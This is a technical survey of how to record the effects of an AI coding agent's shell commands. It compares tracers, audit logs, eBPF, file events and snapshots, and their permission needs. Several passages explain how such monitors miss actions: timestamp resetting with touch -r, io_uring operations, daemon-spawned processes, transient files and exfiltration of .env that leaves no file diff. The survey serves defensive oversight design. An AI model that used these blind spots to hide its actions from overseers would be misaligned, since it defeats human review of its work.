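The closest published measurement to a scan comes from a system that Dong and colleagues tested for comparison. It saved files with `rsync`, which checks sizes and timestamps by default, and it hard-linked unchanged files. Each checkpoint took 143 milliseconds on average, including the linking. The assumed 0.32 seconds is therefore plausible in order of magnitude, though the repositories differed in size from this example.

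### After every command or once per session?

A recorder can do much of this work while the user is waiting for the model. According to *Aegis OS* (2026), which describes a runtime for coding agents, a model typically takes 0.5 to 2 seconds per turn. The 0.32-second scan fits into that pause, so comparing files after every command is practical even without an overlay. Hashing the whole project takes slightly too long, but hashing only the files whose sizes or timestamps have changed adds less than a millisecond to the scan.

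The recorder must finish the comparison before the next command starts, or it will mix the effects of the two commands. A scan also reads files at different moments, so if a server is still running in the background, the scan can read one file before the server changes it and another file after the server changes that one. A filesystem snapshot captures all the files at a single moment, so it doesn't have this problem.

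At the assumed rates, scanning a whole disk with a million files and 200 GB of data would take 10 seconds, and hashing it would take more than seven minutes. The scan could take several times as long if the file information is no longer in memory. A user could reasonably scan the whole disk only at the start and end of a session, and compare just the project after each command. But if the final scan finds a change to `~/.bashrc`, which the shell runs at startup, any of the session's 200 commands could have caused it.

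An overlay or a snapshot makes frequent comparisons possible on larger directory trees. BranchFS took about 0.3 milliseconds to start a new layer, whether the folder below contained 100 files or 10,000. Dong and colleagues put the time for a snapshot with Btrfs or the Linux volume manager LVM at 10 to 100 milliseconds, not including the time to list the differences.

Adding a layer for every command can slow down later reads, because the filesystem may have to search several layers for a file. *TClone* (2026) reports that the first read of a 1 MB file took about 1.3 milliseconds without extra layers and 5.7 milliseconds with 50 extra layers. Merging old layers prevents the stack from growing.

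*ShellVis* (Horowitz and Heer, 2026), a tool that shows the effect of each line of a shell script, uses just two overlays, one on top of the other. Each command writes to the upper overlay. ShellVis then lists the changes, moves them to the lower overlay and empties the upper one for the next command. An example script took 3.5 seconds with the tool and 0.5 seconds without it, but most of the delay came from communication between the script and the tool's server.

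### Nothing to overflow, but much to miss

A build can't make this method drop events, because the recorder doesn't collect any. The files that the build leaves behind stay on the disk until the recorder reads them, so a heavy build makes the comparison take longer but doesn't make it less complete.

The method misses everything that leaves no difference in the files. Take a command that does the following:

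1. It downloads a script and saves it as `setup.js`.
2. The script reads `.env` and sends the content to a server.
3. It replaces the address in `config.json`, starts a program that uses the new address, and restores the old one.
4. It deletes `setup.js`.

The comparison shows no change. It misses a file that existed only while the script ran, an intermediate version of another file, a read, a network connection and several processes. If the script had also written two log files, the comparison would list both but couldn't reliably show which was written first. Their timestamps give only the time of the last write, and a program can set them to any value.

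Houssel and colleagues point out that an attacker can take critical steps between two snapshots without leaving a trace. More frequent comparisons help only if one happens to fall while those steps are under way.

### When the comparison itself is wrong

A scan that compares only file sizes and modification times can miss a change that is still there after the command finishes. For example, a command can replace `port=8080` with `port=9090`, which leaves the size the same, and then restore the old modification time with `touch -r`. The same can happen by accident when a tool copies an older file of equal size over a newer one and preserves its timestamp. Some filesystems also store times with low precision, so two quick writes can get the same timestamp.

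Linux also keeps a change time (ctime) for each file, which the kernel updates whenever the content or permissions change. Ordinary programs can't set it to a chosen value, so a scan that includes it detects the altered port. Hashing also detects the altered port, but it misses a `chmod` that makes a file executable unless the recorder also compares permissions.

Rules about which files to skip cause larger gaps. Git normally leaves out everything that matches a project's `.gitignore` file, which often includes `node_modules`, `build/` and `.env`. Git can list the ignored files, but the list doesn't show whether an untracked `.env` has changed. Git also doesn't track its own `.git` folder, so if a command puts a script in `.git/hooks` that runs at the next commit, `git status` won't show it.

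These gaps affect agents as well as people. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), the instructions for a shell tool tell the model that the tool doesn't track changed files and that it should run `git status` or `git diff` afterwards. If the command commits its changes, both can show no changes even though many files differ from their state before the command. A recorder that uses Git should therefore note the current commit before the command runs and compare the files with that commit afterwards.

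A comparison also misses changes outside the chosen directory tree. A package install can fill a cache in the user's home folder, and a script can write to `/tmp` or alter `~/.ssh`. A link inside the project may also lead to a file outside it. In BranchFS, a program that follows a link with an absolute path outside the branch reaches the original file. In the macOS prototype by Horowitz and Heer, a command that names a file by its full path, rather than relative to the current folder, bypasses the overlay. Changes made in either of these ways affect the real files but don't appear in the record.

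### Changes by someone else

If the user corrects a typo in `README.md` while the agent's tests are running, a before-and-after comparison attributes the edit to the test command. If the test command also changes `README.md`, the comparison shows both changes as one difference. Changes can be misattributed even when the user edits nothing. For example, a development server that the agent started ten commands ago may write a log file during a later command, and the log will appear among that command's effects.

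Horowitz and Heer acknowledge that their tool can credit a change to the wrong command when several commands write at the same time. They suggest combining it with a tracer that follows individual processes. A snapshot of the whole filesystem makes the problem worse because it also includes files written by the browser, the mail program and the operating system.

An overlay can at least separate the agent's changes from the user's. If only the agent's processes use the overlay, their writes go to the upper layer and the user's edits go to the original files. This works best if the lower layer is a fixed snapshot, because Linux's OverlayFS doesn't guarantee what a program will see if the lower files change while the overlay is in use. The two sets of changes still have to be combined eventually, and if the agent and the user both edited `README.md`, someone has to merge the versions.

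### The earlier content

Undoing a command requires the files' old content, which has to come from the saved starting state because an event log doesn't contain it. A hash can confirm that a backup is the right one, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash.

A recorder that scans or hashes files therefore needs a separate copy, and making one can take longer than finding the differences. Dong and colleagues give these ranges for saving the files of an agent's sandbox:

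| Method | Time | Amount of copying |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the folder | 100 ms–10 s | the whole folder |
| Git worktree | 100 ms–1 s | grows with the number of files |
| Docker commit | 50 ms–10 s | the container's changed layer |
| Btrfs or LVM snapshot | 10–100 ms | little |

In its developers' own tests, a modified version of OverlayFS took 0.07 milliseconds to freeze the current upper layer and start a new one, and 0.19 milliseconds to return to an earlier state. Copying a repository took between 187 and 631 milliseconds, depending on the project. Ordinary OverlayFS can't switch layers while the agent is working, because its layers are fixed when it is mounted.

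A Git worktree is a second working copy of a project. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) explains that creating one duplicates every tracked file, even those the agent never changes, while a copy-on-write system copies a file only when it is first modified. A worktree also starts without untracked files such as `node_modules` and `.env`, so it is an incomplete backup.

macOS offers a faster way to copy a folder. Its APFS filesystem can create a clone that shares the original's data until one of them changes. In the tests in *Aegis OS*, cloning a whole folder with one system call took 6.3 milliseconds, compared with 99 for cloning it file by file and 125 for creating a Git worktree. With ten agents working on separate clones, copy-on-write reduced disk use by 94% to 97.5%.

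The recorder should save the state immediately before each command. If it saves only once per session, the user can't undo the last command without also undoing all the earlier ones. A copy made a few minutes before the command may lack the user's latest edits, and restoring it would delete them. Saving after every command also preserves file versions that later commands overwrite, but not versions that a single command both creates and overwrites.

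### Inferring causes from snapshots

Some of the missing causes can be worked out from the files. *Cost-effective Attack Forensics by Recording and Correlating File System Changes* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes ARTISAN, a system for investigating attacks on small devices such as smart-home hubs. ARTISAN takes a ZFS snapshot every minute and uses `zfs diff` to list the files created, modified, deleted or renamed since the previous snapshot. It doesn't record any system calls.

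In one of their examples, an attacker puts a malicious macro into an office document. The macro writes a script, `shell.sh`, which collects the user's mail and contacts in `/tmp/secret.txt`. Someone later finds a copy of that file in a shared folder. ARTISAN starts from the copy and works backwards:

1. The two files have matching content, so one is probably a copy of the other.
2. The code of `shell.sh` contains instructions to read the mail and contacts and to write `secret.txt`.
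3. The macro in the document contains an instruction to write `shell.sh`.

ARTISAN weights matches on rare content more heavily than matches on text that occurs in many files, and drops files that are only weakly connected to the starting point.

Yu and colleagues tested it with 16 attacks on three smart-home hubs, a phone and a personal computer. On the Postmark file benchmark, its average collector CPU overhead was 3.68%, compared with 5.50% for eAudit and more than 40% for two systems based on Linux Audit. On the personal computer, it stored 3.5 GB in a week, while eAudit stored 8.5 GB. A recorder for a coding agent would probably have higher overhead, because it would take a snapshot after every command and agents can run many commands a minute.

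ARTISAN averaged 93.9% precision (the share of reported items that belonged to the attack) and 98.8% recall (the share of the attack's items that it reported). eAudit averaged 75.1% precision and 95.6% recall. ARTISAN's developers ran the comparison and labelled the correct answers by hand. They had designed ARTISAN for devices that do a few regular tasks.

On the personal computer, which is more like a developer's machine, eAudit instead did better than ARTISAN. In the two attacks on it, eAudit's precision was 100% and its recall almost 97%, compared with about 87% and 91% for ARTISAN. These attacks injected code into the memory of running programs, which left no trace in the files.

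Snapshots taken one minute apart also miss the intermediate versions of a file that a program rewrites several times between them. Yu and colleagues report that a ZFS setting still lets them read files deleted between snapshots. On a developer's machine, keeping every temporary file that a build deletes could take up a lot of space.

Reading a script's code also shows only what the script could have done. If `shell.sh` contains a command to read `.env` but stops with an error before reaching it, the analysis may still report the read. An investigator can also miss a read that did happen. The disguised dependency check in the tests by Wu and colleagues read `.env` but changed no files, so an investigator would have had no suspicious file to start from.

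## Which effects does each mechanism miss even when no event is lost?

Each mechanism records only certain kinds of effect, so it can miss part of what a command did even when it loses no events. Following one ordinary command through all five mechanisms shows what each one misses.

### One setup script

Suppose that an agent prepares a JavaScript project for testing with `bash scripts/setup.sh`. The script has six steps:

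1. `npm install` reads an access token from `~/.npmrc` and downloads packages into `node_modules`.
2. npm runs an install script that came with one of the packages. The install script compiles and links a small C++ library, `addon.node`.
3. The install script adds a line to `~/.bashrc`.
4. `curl` downloads test data to `data/users.csv`.
5. A Python program writes `/tmp/setup.tmp`, uses it to generate `config.json`, and deletes it.
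6. `docker` asks the Docker daemon, a background program that runs containers, to start a PostgreSQL database. The database keeps its files in the project's `pgdata/` folder.

We assume that no mechanism drops anything and that each has a wide scope. The ptrace recorder follows the script and all its descendants. Linux Audit and the eBPF recorder cover the whole machine, fanotify watches the whole file system, and state diffing compares snapshots of the whole disk.

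In step 1, all five mechanisms record the new packages. ptrace, Linux Audit and eBPF also show that npm opened `~/.npmrc` and connected to the package registry. fanotify reports that the file was opened, with npm's process ID, but not the connection, and the snapshots show neither.

In step 2, the three tracing mechanisms record the compiler and linker with their arguments and parent processes. fanotify can report that a process opened the compiler for execution, but not the compiler's arguments. The snapshots contain the finished `addon.node` but no record of what produced it.

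Every mechanism records the change to `~/.bashrc` in step 3, but only the snapshots automatically include the old version. In step 4, the tracing mechanisms record the address and port that `curl` connected to, while fanotify and the snapshots record only the new file. In step 5, the snapshots show `config.json` but not the temporary file. fanotify reports the temporary file's creation and deletion, but its content may be gone before the watcher can read it.

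In step 6, ptrace records that the `docker` program connected to the daemon and can record the request it sent, but it doesn't record what the daemon did next. Linux Audit and eBPF log the database's processes because they cover the whole machine. fanotify and the snapshots show the new files in `pgdata/`.

In the table, "yes" means the mechanism can record the effect, and "partly" means the record lacks something needed to review or undo the effect.

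| Effect | ptrace | Linux Audit | eBPF | File events | State diffing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New files in the project and home folder | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Old content of `~/.bashrc` | partly | no | no | partly | yes |
| Reading of `~/.npmrc` | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Processes of the install script | yes | yes | yes | partly | no |
| Connection to the download server | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
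| Temporary file | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Request to the Docker daemon | yes | partly | yes | no | no |
| Processes of the database | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Files of the database in `pgdata/` | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| File change through mapped memory | partly | partly | partly | partly | yes |
| File change through io_uring | no | partly | partly | yes | yes |
| Changes on remote servers | no | no | no | no | no |

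The file-event column applies to fanotify. FSEvents and the USN journal report only changes to files, so on macOS and Windows the entry for reading `~/.npmrc` would be "no". A "yes" doesn't guarantee that the log links the effect to the command that caused it. For example, the Linux Audit log contains the database's processes but doesn't connect them to `setup.sh`.

### Requests and operations

An eBPF recorder's observations depend on where its programs attach. *Verifying the Reliability of Operating System-Level Information Flow Control in Linux* (Georget, Jaume and colleagues, 2017) lists the stages of a typical system call: the kernel makes basic checks, makes more advanced checks and takes locks, runs the LSM hooks, performs the operation, releases the locks and returns. A hook at the entry of the call runs before all these stages, so it records the request. An LSM hook records an operation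 that the kernel is about to perform.

If `rm` tries to delete a file that doesn't exist, the kernel returns an error before reaching the LSM hook for deletions, so a system-call hook records the attempt but an LSM hook doesn't. The same usually happens when ordinary file permissions forbid a program to read a private key. But a system-call log also contains many harmless failures. For example, a compiler looks for each header file in several folders, and most of those requests fail.

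System calls and LSM security checks also don't correspond one to one. A single `openat` call that creates a file passes several checks, including one for the creation and one for the opening. Conversely, several system calls can lead to the same check, so Houssel and colleagues note that LSM programs can't distinguish individual system calls. This is often convenient for recording effects, because a hook on the deletion check covers both `unlink` and `unlinkat`, and its developer doesn't need to know every call that can delete a file. Houssel and colleagues count 265 LSM hooks and 407 system calls in Linux 6.14.

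An LSM hook receives the kernel's own objects instead of the text that the program supplied, so the recorder may have to reconstruct the file's path. This takes some care with containers, because a file's path can differ inside and outside the container. For example, PostgreSQL in step 6 might open `/var/lib/postgresql/data/base`, which is `pgdata/base` in the project outside the container. But an LSM hook receives the kernel's copy of the arguments, while those that a recorder reads at the entry of a call can differ from what the kernel finally uses.

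### Operations through io_uring

io_uring is a Linux interface that lets a program request many operations without making a system call for each one. The program and the kernel share two queues in memory. The program puts its requests in one queue, for example to open a file or write to it, and the kernel puts the results in the other. One call to `io_uring_enter` can submit a whole batch.

A recorder that hooks `openat` misses files that a program opens through io_uring, and so does `strace`. At most, they record the call that submitted the batch of requests, which gives the number of requests but not the files. LSM hooks can still detect the opening, because the kernel runs its security checks wherever the request came from. File-event interfaces and snapshots also catch changes made this way, because they depend on what happens to the files.

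Linux Audit could miss io_uring operations until Linux 5.16. Phoronix's *SELinux/LSM/Smack Controls + Auditing For IO_uring Comes With Linux 5.16* quotes the statement, from the request to add the missing support, that io_uring operations "are *not* syscalls". Audit now has a separate record type for them, though the kernel can exempt individual kinds of operation. Rules written only for ordinary system calls may therefore not cover io_uring.

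This gap is probably small for most agent commands, because shells, compilers and the usual file utilities mainly make ordinary system calls. Node.js is a possible exception. Its I/O library can use io_uring for file operations, although recent versions leave this off by default. A recorder can at least log each call to `io_uring_setup`, which creates the queues, and warn the user that its list of file operations may be incomplete.

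### Writes without a write call

Some linkers, including LLVM's `lld`, write their output through memory mapping. If the install script in step 2 uses one, it creates `addon.node` as follows:

1. The linker opens a new file and sets its size.
2. It calls `mmap`, which makes the file's content appear as part of the linker's memory.
3. It stores the compiled code there with ordinary processor instructions.
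4. It removes the mapping with `munmap` and closes the file. The kernel can write the changed memory to the disk later.

When a program changes a file through a memory mapping, a log of system calls contains the file's opening, mapping and unmapping, but no `write`. Georget, Jaume and colleagues (2017), in *Information Flow Tracking for Linux Handling Concurrent System Calls and Shared Memory*, explain that a tracker can't see the individual reads and writes to the mapped memory, so it has to assume that data may flow at any time between the mapping and the unmapping.

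A recorder can do the same and list the file as possibly changed. To avoid many false entries, it can check the arguments of `mmap`. Only a shared mapping with write access can change the file, and programs normally load their libraries through private mappings. The record still doesn't show how many times the linker changed the file, or in what order. Comparing the file before and after the command does show whether it changed.

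### A logged write is not a copy of the data

The install script in step 3 changes `~/.bashrc` with an ordinary `write` call. If the new line has 41 characters, Linux Audit records the file descriptor, the text's memory address and its length, but not the text itself. `strace` prints the text, but only the first 32 bytes by default. The user can raise this limit, which makes the log longer.

An undo normally needs the old content, but this script only added to the end of the file. Removing the last 41 bytes restores the old version, as long as nobody has changed the file since.

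State diffing preserves both versions of a file, but the reviewer may still have to interpret them. In one test by Wu and colleagues, the command `make migrate` unexpectedly dropped three tables from a database. The diff showed that `app.db` had shrunk from 32 KB to 20 KB. The model reviewing the command blocked it on that basis, but identifying the dropped tables would require opening both versions with database software. A system call trace would have been even less informative, since it shows only reads and writes at positions within the file.

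### Work that a daemon does

`strace -f` follows a program's descendants. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) relies on this to keep agent sessions apart. Each session ran in its own container, with one `strace` attached to the container's first process, so every event in the log came from that process or one of its descendants.

In step 6, `setup.sh` started the `docker` program, which sent a request to the daemon and ended. The daemon, which was running before the agent started, launched the database through its own helper processes, so the database isn't a descendant of `setup.sh`. A ptrace recorder attached to the script therefore misses the download of the database's software, the new processes and everything they write.

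Other development tools work the same way. Gradle, a build tool for Java, normally keeps a daemon running between builds so that the next one starts faster. If the user started that daemon before the recorded session, `gradle test` can compile the whole project outside the agent's process tree. A record of that tree would then show a short-lived client and its connection to the daemon. The compiled files would appear only in a before-and-after comparison of the files.

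Recording the whole machine captures the daemon's work but doesn't show what caused it. The time of the work is a useful clue if only one program is using Docker. The container's ID is a more reliable link. The daemon includes it in its reply to the request to create the container, and Docker normally puts it in the name of the container's cgroup. An eBPF recorder that stores both the reply and the cgroup could match the database's processes to the script. It would need separate code for each kind of daemon, because Gradle's requests have a different format.

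*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general approach that follows files. Its eBPF recorder marks the agent's processes, any file that a marked process writes to, and any other process that reads a marked file. In the paper's test, an agent's script wrote a file and renamed it, and an unrelated monitoring program then read it. Each of the recorder's two versions reconstructed this chain in all 30 runs, on both an x86 and an ARM machine.

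The method would help with part of step 6. If the database reads the new `config.json`, the recorder can connect the database to the agent. But the `docker` program normally contacts the daemon through a Unix socket, and Cui and colleagues list Unix sockets among the channels that their recorder doesn't observe yet, so the request itself would not create a link.

Marking can also create false links. A backup program that reads a marked `config.json` becomes marked, and so does every file it writes afterwards, even if the backup has nothing to do with the agent's task. Cui and colleagues accept some false links to avoid missing real ones. The marks on files exist only in memory, so they disappear after a restart, and can do so earlier if the kernel needs the space.

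### Remote effects

When `setup.sh` contacts the registry or the download server, the local machine can record the connection but not what the server did. If the migration that Wu and colleagues tested had used a hosted database instead of `app.db`, the tables would have disappeared with no change to any local file, and the trace would have shown a connection to the database's address and an exchange of encrypted data.

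A connection record may not identify the server a script is ultimately trying to reach. In the disguised dependency check tested by Wu and colleagues, the sandbox had no network access, and the script made 16 connection attempts to each address it tried, all on port 53. Programs normally use this port to look up the address for a server's name, so the attempts probably show which name servers the script tried to query, not its intended destination.

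eBPF can record more than the address, because its programs can also attach to functions in user-space software. AgentSight uses this to read an agent's exchanges with its language model in unencrypted form. A similar recorder could save the text of a database command or a web request, provided that it supports the encryption library in use. The text shows what the command asked for, and the reply shows what the server claims to have done.

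Wu and colleagues suggest another method, routing requests to a proxy that records them and returns placeholder answers. Nothing then reaches the real server, so the user can review the request first. This wouldn't work for step 1, since npm needs the actual packages to finish the installation.

### Is any set of hooks complete?

The table applies to a recorder that hooks every relevant place in the kernel. In practice, developers choose which places to hook and may overlook some. Houssel and colleagues found that the recorders based on system calls differ widely in which calls they cover, and that none of the developers had checked whether their chosen set was sufficient.

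Such sets can differ a lot between tools. According to Houssel and colleagues, Falco's attack-detection rules refer to 41 system calls and Tracee's to 19. Tracee's set includes `rename` and `write`, but not `unlink` or `unlinkat`. Both tools can record other calls, but a user who limited Tracee to the calls in its rules would get no record of the deletion in step 5.

The coverage of LSM hooks depends partly on where the kernel's developers placed them. *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework* (Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang, 2002) points out that verifying the placement of these hooks is harder than intercepting system calls. Every system call enters the kernel in the same way, but the hooks are scattered through its code.

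Georget and colleagues examined the placement of LSM hooks in system calls that move data between files, processes and communication channels. They treated the code of each call as a graph of instructions and searched for paths that move data without passing a hook. Many of these paths can never run, for example because one step sets a variable to 3 and a later one requires it to be less than 2. The researchers used a solver to eliminate paths with such contradictions and counted each remaining path as a gap.

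Their published results list 38 system calls:

| Purpose | Calls examined | Fully covered |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and writing files | 10 | 10 |
| Moving data through pipes | 3 | 0 |
| Sending and receiving network messages | 8 | 6 |
| Starting processes and programs | 5 | 5 |
| Message queues | 4 | 2 |
| Mapped and shared memory, access to other processes' memory | 8 | 8 |

Three of the seven calls with gaps had no LSM hook: `tee`, which copies data between pipes, and the two calls that send and receive messages through POSIX message queues. The other four had a hook on only some paths. For instance, `splice` lacked one when it moved data from one pipe to another.

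*Suivi de flux d’information correct sous Linux* (Georget, Jaume et al., 2017) analyses Linux 4.3 and concludes that LSM remains suitable for tracking data because the uncovered paths are a small fraction of the total. Some of those paths may be impossible in practice, since the analysis is cautious.

These gaps matter less for recording an agent's commands than for tracking secret data, because none of the seven calls creates, renames or deletes a file. However, the 38 calls don't include `unlink`, `rename` or `connect`, so the good results for reading and writing don't prove that the hooks for deletions and network connections are complete.

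Some of the gaps in LSM exist because kernel developers designed it to control access. An access check is necessary when a program gains access to a file or a piece of memory, but not when it gives up that access. A recorder must also capture the end of a mapping. Houssel and colleagues list memory unmapping and the release of shared memory among the places where hooks were missing.

Houssel and colleagues report that the standard kernel now includes only some of the proposed additions, so the 2017 results may be too pessimistic for a current machine. None of these studies has repeated the analysis on a recent kernel. When Georget proposed a hook for `splice` in 2016, kernel reviewers objected to adding hooks without an existing use for them, and CamFlow (2021) still supplied the additions as a separate patch for Linux 5.15.4.

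### What a second mechanism adds

Adding snapshots to a tracer fills most of its gaps in file coverage. The snapshots capture the old `~/.bashrc`, the finished `addon.node`, the database's files and changes made through io_uring. The tracer records the processes, reads, connections and temporary files that snapshots miss. Replacing a ptrace recorder with one that covers the whole machine also captures the daemon's processes.

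fanotify adds less to a tracer that covers the whole machine, because the two observe many of the same file operations. It is more useful alongside ptrace. If `pgdata/` changes, fanotify can show which process outside the script's process tree was responsible, while a snapshot shows only the new files.

Two ptrace tools can't attach to the same process at once, so one can't record what the other misses during the same run. *DynaCI* (2026), which generates automated build workflows from a developer's commands, runs the commands twice because it needs both `strace` and `ltrace`, which records calls to library functions. A second run of `setup.sh` might behave differently, with the packages already installed and the database already running.

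Snapshots can also help a developer test whether the chosen hooks are sufficient. Each file that differs between two snapshots should have a matching event in the trace. If `config.json` has changed but no process in the trace opened it for writing, either the recorder is missing a hook or another program made the change. The test doesn't work for reads or connections.

No combination of the five mechanisms records what a remote server did, or the individual changes that a program makes through mapped memory. The mechanisms also can't generally show what a program did with the data it read. The reports by Wu and colleagues link an output to files that the same process read earlier, and label the link "same actor, read before consequence". In step 1, npm reads the token in `~/.npmrc` and then connects to the registry, which is how it normally logs in. If the install script read the same file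 and then contacted another server, the record would contain a similar pair of events and might not show whether the script had sent the token.

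## What permissions and platforms does each mechanism need?

On Linux, any user can run `strace` on their own commands, but Linux Audit and eBPF recorders need administrator rights. macOS and Windows have no direct equivalents of these tools, and their own tracers, Endpoint Security on macOS and Event Tracing for Windows (ETW), normally need administrator rights too. Scanning files for changes works on any platform and needs only an ordinary account that can read the files.

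The table covers the usual places where a coding agent runs. "User" means an ordinary account is enough, and "admin" means the recorder needs administrator rights. A CI (continuous integration) runner is a machine that builds and tests each new version of a project. The CI entries are for a fresh virtual machine on which the job can use `sudo`, like the Linux runners that GitHub hosts. If the job runs in a container, the container column applies. WSL2 is the part of Windows that runs Linux in a virtual machine.

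| Mechanism | Linux laptop | Docker container, default settings | CI runner | Mac | Windows | WSL2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ptrace | user | user | user | no | no | user |
| Linux Audit | admin | no | admin | no | no | admin, if the kernel includes it |
| eBPF | admin | no | admin | no | no | admin |
| The system's own tracer | – | – | – | admin, plus approvals | admin | – |
| File events for chosen folders | user | user | user | user | user | user |
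| File events for a whole volume | admin | no | admin | user | admin | admin |
| Scanning or hashing files | user | user | user | user | user | user |
| Overlay, snapshot or clone | admin, sometimes user | no | admin | user | admin | admin, sometimes user |

### Permission to use ptrace

Before one process can attach to another that is already running, the kernel makes several checks, which Linux man-pages describe in detail:

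1. The user and group IDs of the two processes must match, or the tracer must have `CAP_SYS_PTRACE`. This is a capability, one of the separate rights into which Linux divides an administrator's power.
2. The target must be "dumpable". A program that holds secrets can switch this attribute off, as `ssh-agent` does.
3. The target must not have capabilities that the tracer lacks, unless the tracer has `CAP_SYS_PTRACE`.
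4. No security module may object.

Yama is a security module that further restricts ptrace through the setting `/proc/sys/kernel/yama/ptrace_scope`, which has four values. With 0, Yama adds no restriction. With the default of 1, a process can attach only to its own descendants, unless it has `CAP_SYS_PTRACE` or the target has given it permission. With 2, every tracer needs `CAP_SYS_PTRACE`, even one that starts the command itself. With 3, no process can trace another, and an administrator can't change the setting without a reboot.

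Under Yama's default setting, any user can run `strace make`, but only root can attach to a running process with `strace -p 1234`, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Yama* page. A recorder that launches the agent's shell therefore needs no special rights.

Some sandboxes use a user namespace, a Linux feature that gives an ordinary user administrator-like powers within a limited environment. According to the Linux man-pages, a process outside the namespace has all capabilities inside it if it runs as the user who created the namespace. A recorder run by that user outside the sandbox can therefore attach to the agent's processes even when Yama is set to 1 or 2.

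The main practical obstacle to using `strace` is `sudo`, which relies on the setuid bit, a file setting that makes a program run with its owner's rights. According to the *strace(1)* manual page, setuid programs don't get those rights while `strace` is tracing them. Running an agent under an ordinary user's `strace` therefore makes commands such as `sudo apt install libpq-dev` fail. An administrator can avoid this by running `strace` as root with the `-u` option, which runs the agent's shell under its normal account.

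### Rights for Linux Audit and eBPF

The Linux manual's *capabilities(7)* lists three capabilities for Linux Audit: `CAP_AUDIT_CONTROL` for changing the rules, `CAP_AUDIT_WRITE` for adding records, and `CAP_AUDIT_READ`, available since Linux 3.16, for reading a copy of the log. These aren't enough inside an ordinary container, because the kernel accepts rule changes only from processes in its original user and process namespaces. The kernel also has only one set of audit rules and one main log, so containers on the same machine can't each have their own auditd.

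eBPF needed the very broad `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` until Linux 5.8 introduced two narrower capabilities. `CAP_BPF` covers eBPF itself, and `CAP_PERFMON` covers the tracing of other programs. LSM programs need `CAP_MAC_ADMIN` as well as `CAP_BPF`, according to Bobrowski (2026), in *append bpf to CONFIG_LSM*. Most distributions don't let ordinary users load eBPF programs at all. Where an administrator has allowed it, ordinary users can load only a few kinds for handling network traffic, none of which can record a command.

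An eBPF program also depends on how the running kernel lays out its data structures. The position of a field, such as a process's parent, can change between kernel versions. Current kernels usually include a description of these structures, called BTF (BPF Type Format), in `/sys/kernel/btf/vmlinux`. With BTF, a developer can compile a recorder once, and it adjusts to each kernel when it starts. fentry and LSM programs need BTF. eAudit uses the BCC toolkit, which instead compiles the eBPF code on the user's machine. This normally requires a compiler library and the matching kernel headers.

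Houssel and colleagues give these minimum kernel versions:

| Kind of eBPF program | Linux version |
|---|---|
| kprobe | 4.1 |
| uprobe (functions in user-space programs) | 4.3 |
| tracepoint | 4.7 |
| fentry/fexit | 5.5 |
| LSM, whole machine | 5.7 |
| LSM, single container or other cgroup | 6.0 |

A complete recorder can need a newer kernel than its hooks do. eAudit uses only tracepoints, but its ring buffer requires Linux 5.8. The Linux 6.0 requirement is becoming less of a problem. Houssel and colleagues note that 5.10 and 5.15 are the only kernels older than 6.0 that still receive long-term support, which ends for both in December 2026.

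A kernel's version number doesn't always reveal which eBPF features it supports, because some distributions add newer features to old kernels. For example, Microsoft supports the eBPF sensor in its Defender security software on Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7.6, which uses kernel 3.10. An installer should therefore test whether the program loads and records an event. A program that works on one kernel may still fail on the next, because kprobe and fentry programs can attach to internal functions that kernel developers may rename or remove. Tracepoints and LSM hooks change less often.

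### Do distributions activate LSM programs?

An administrator can activate LSM hooks for BPF on Ubuntu by adding `bpf` to the `lsm=` list in the boot parameters and restarting. According to Launchpad's *kernel: Enable CONFIG_BPF_LSM on Ubuntu*, Ubuntu agreed to compile the feature into its kernels from version 21.04 on, but not to add it to the list of active security modules. Sekar and colleagues therefore overstated the difficulty in 2024 when they wrote that using LSM hooks on Ubuntu meant rebuilding the kernel, which was their reason for designing eAudit without them.

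Ubuntu still hadn't enabled the BPF LSM by default in September 2026, when Bobrowski proposed doing so. Sekar and colleagues had suggested that distributions were worried about faulty programs, because an LSM program can break the system by refusing operations. Bobrowski says the reason was speed. The module used to add an indirect function call to every security check, and Ubuntu was waiting for the kernel developers to remove that overhead, which they did in Linux 6.12.

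Most other distributions already activate BPF LSM. Bobrowski's first version of the patch lists Red Hat Enterprise Linux, Fedora, SUSE, Debian, Arch and Oracle's kernel. According to Oracle's *BPF-LSM Enabled at Boot*, Oracle's version 7 kernels needed the boot parameter until an update to the 5.15 series. *CONFIG_BPF_LSM not enabled in linux-raspi arm64 kernel* (2026) reports that Ubuntu 24.04's Raspberry Pi kernel, unlike the standard one, was built without the feature, so the boot parameter has no effect.

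On an Ubuntu kernel where the `bpf` security module is inactive, an LSM program attaches without an error but never runs. A recorder that checked only for errors could therefore report no deletions after a command had deleted a whole folder. The file `/sys/kernel/security/lsm` should list `bpf` among the active modules. Opening a test file and looking for the event is a better check because it tests the program itself.

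Bobrowski points out that users can't always change the boot parameters, for example on cloud images and managed Kubernetes nodes. Hosted CI runners have the same limitation, because the provider normally discards the machine after the job. On such machines, a recorder can attach fentry or kprobe programs to the kernel functions that call the security checks, as Houssel and colleagues did in their tests. These programs don't need the LSM module to be active, but they need a second hook to record the outcome.

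### File events and overlays on Linux

inotify needs no special rights beyond permission to read the watched files and folders. fanotify needed `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` until Linux 5.13, which opened a limited version to ordinary users. The limited version can't watch a whole mount or file system, hold back an open request, or show the process ID of another program. Without administrator rights, then, fanotify loses most of its advantages over inotify for recording an agent.

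Mounting an overlay normally requires administrator rights. Since Linux 5.11, an ordinary user can mount one inside a user namespace, but distributions can restrict these namespaces because they expose more of the kernel to attack. Ubuntu 24.04 and later deny them by default to unprivileged programs that lack a suitable AppArmor profile (a set of rules for one program). A user installing the recorder on a current Ubuntu laptop may therefore need administrator rights once, to add a profile for it.

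The recorder must also start the agent's shell inside the namespace, since the overlay is mounted only there. `sudo` doesn't give commands real administrator rights in the namespace, so installing system packages will usually fail.

### Containers and hosted sandboxes

Docker's default seccomp filter blocks about 44 of more than 300 system calls. *Seccomp security profiles for Docker* lists `bpf`, `mount` and the calls that create new namespaces among them, so neither an eBPF recorder nor an overlay works from inside the container. The filter blocks ptrace only on kernels older than 4.8, where a tracer could use it to bypass the filter. On newer kernels, `strace` can record commands that it starts inside the container.

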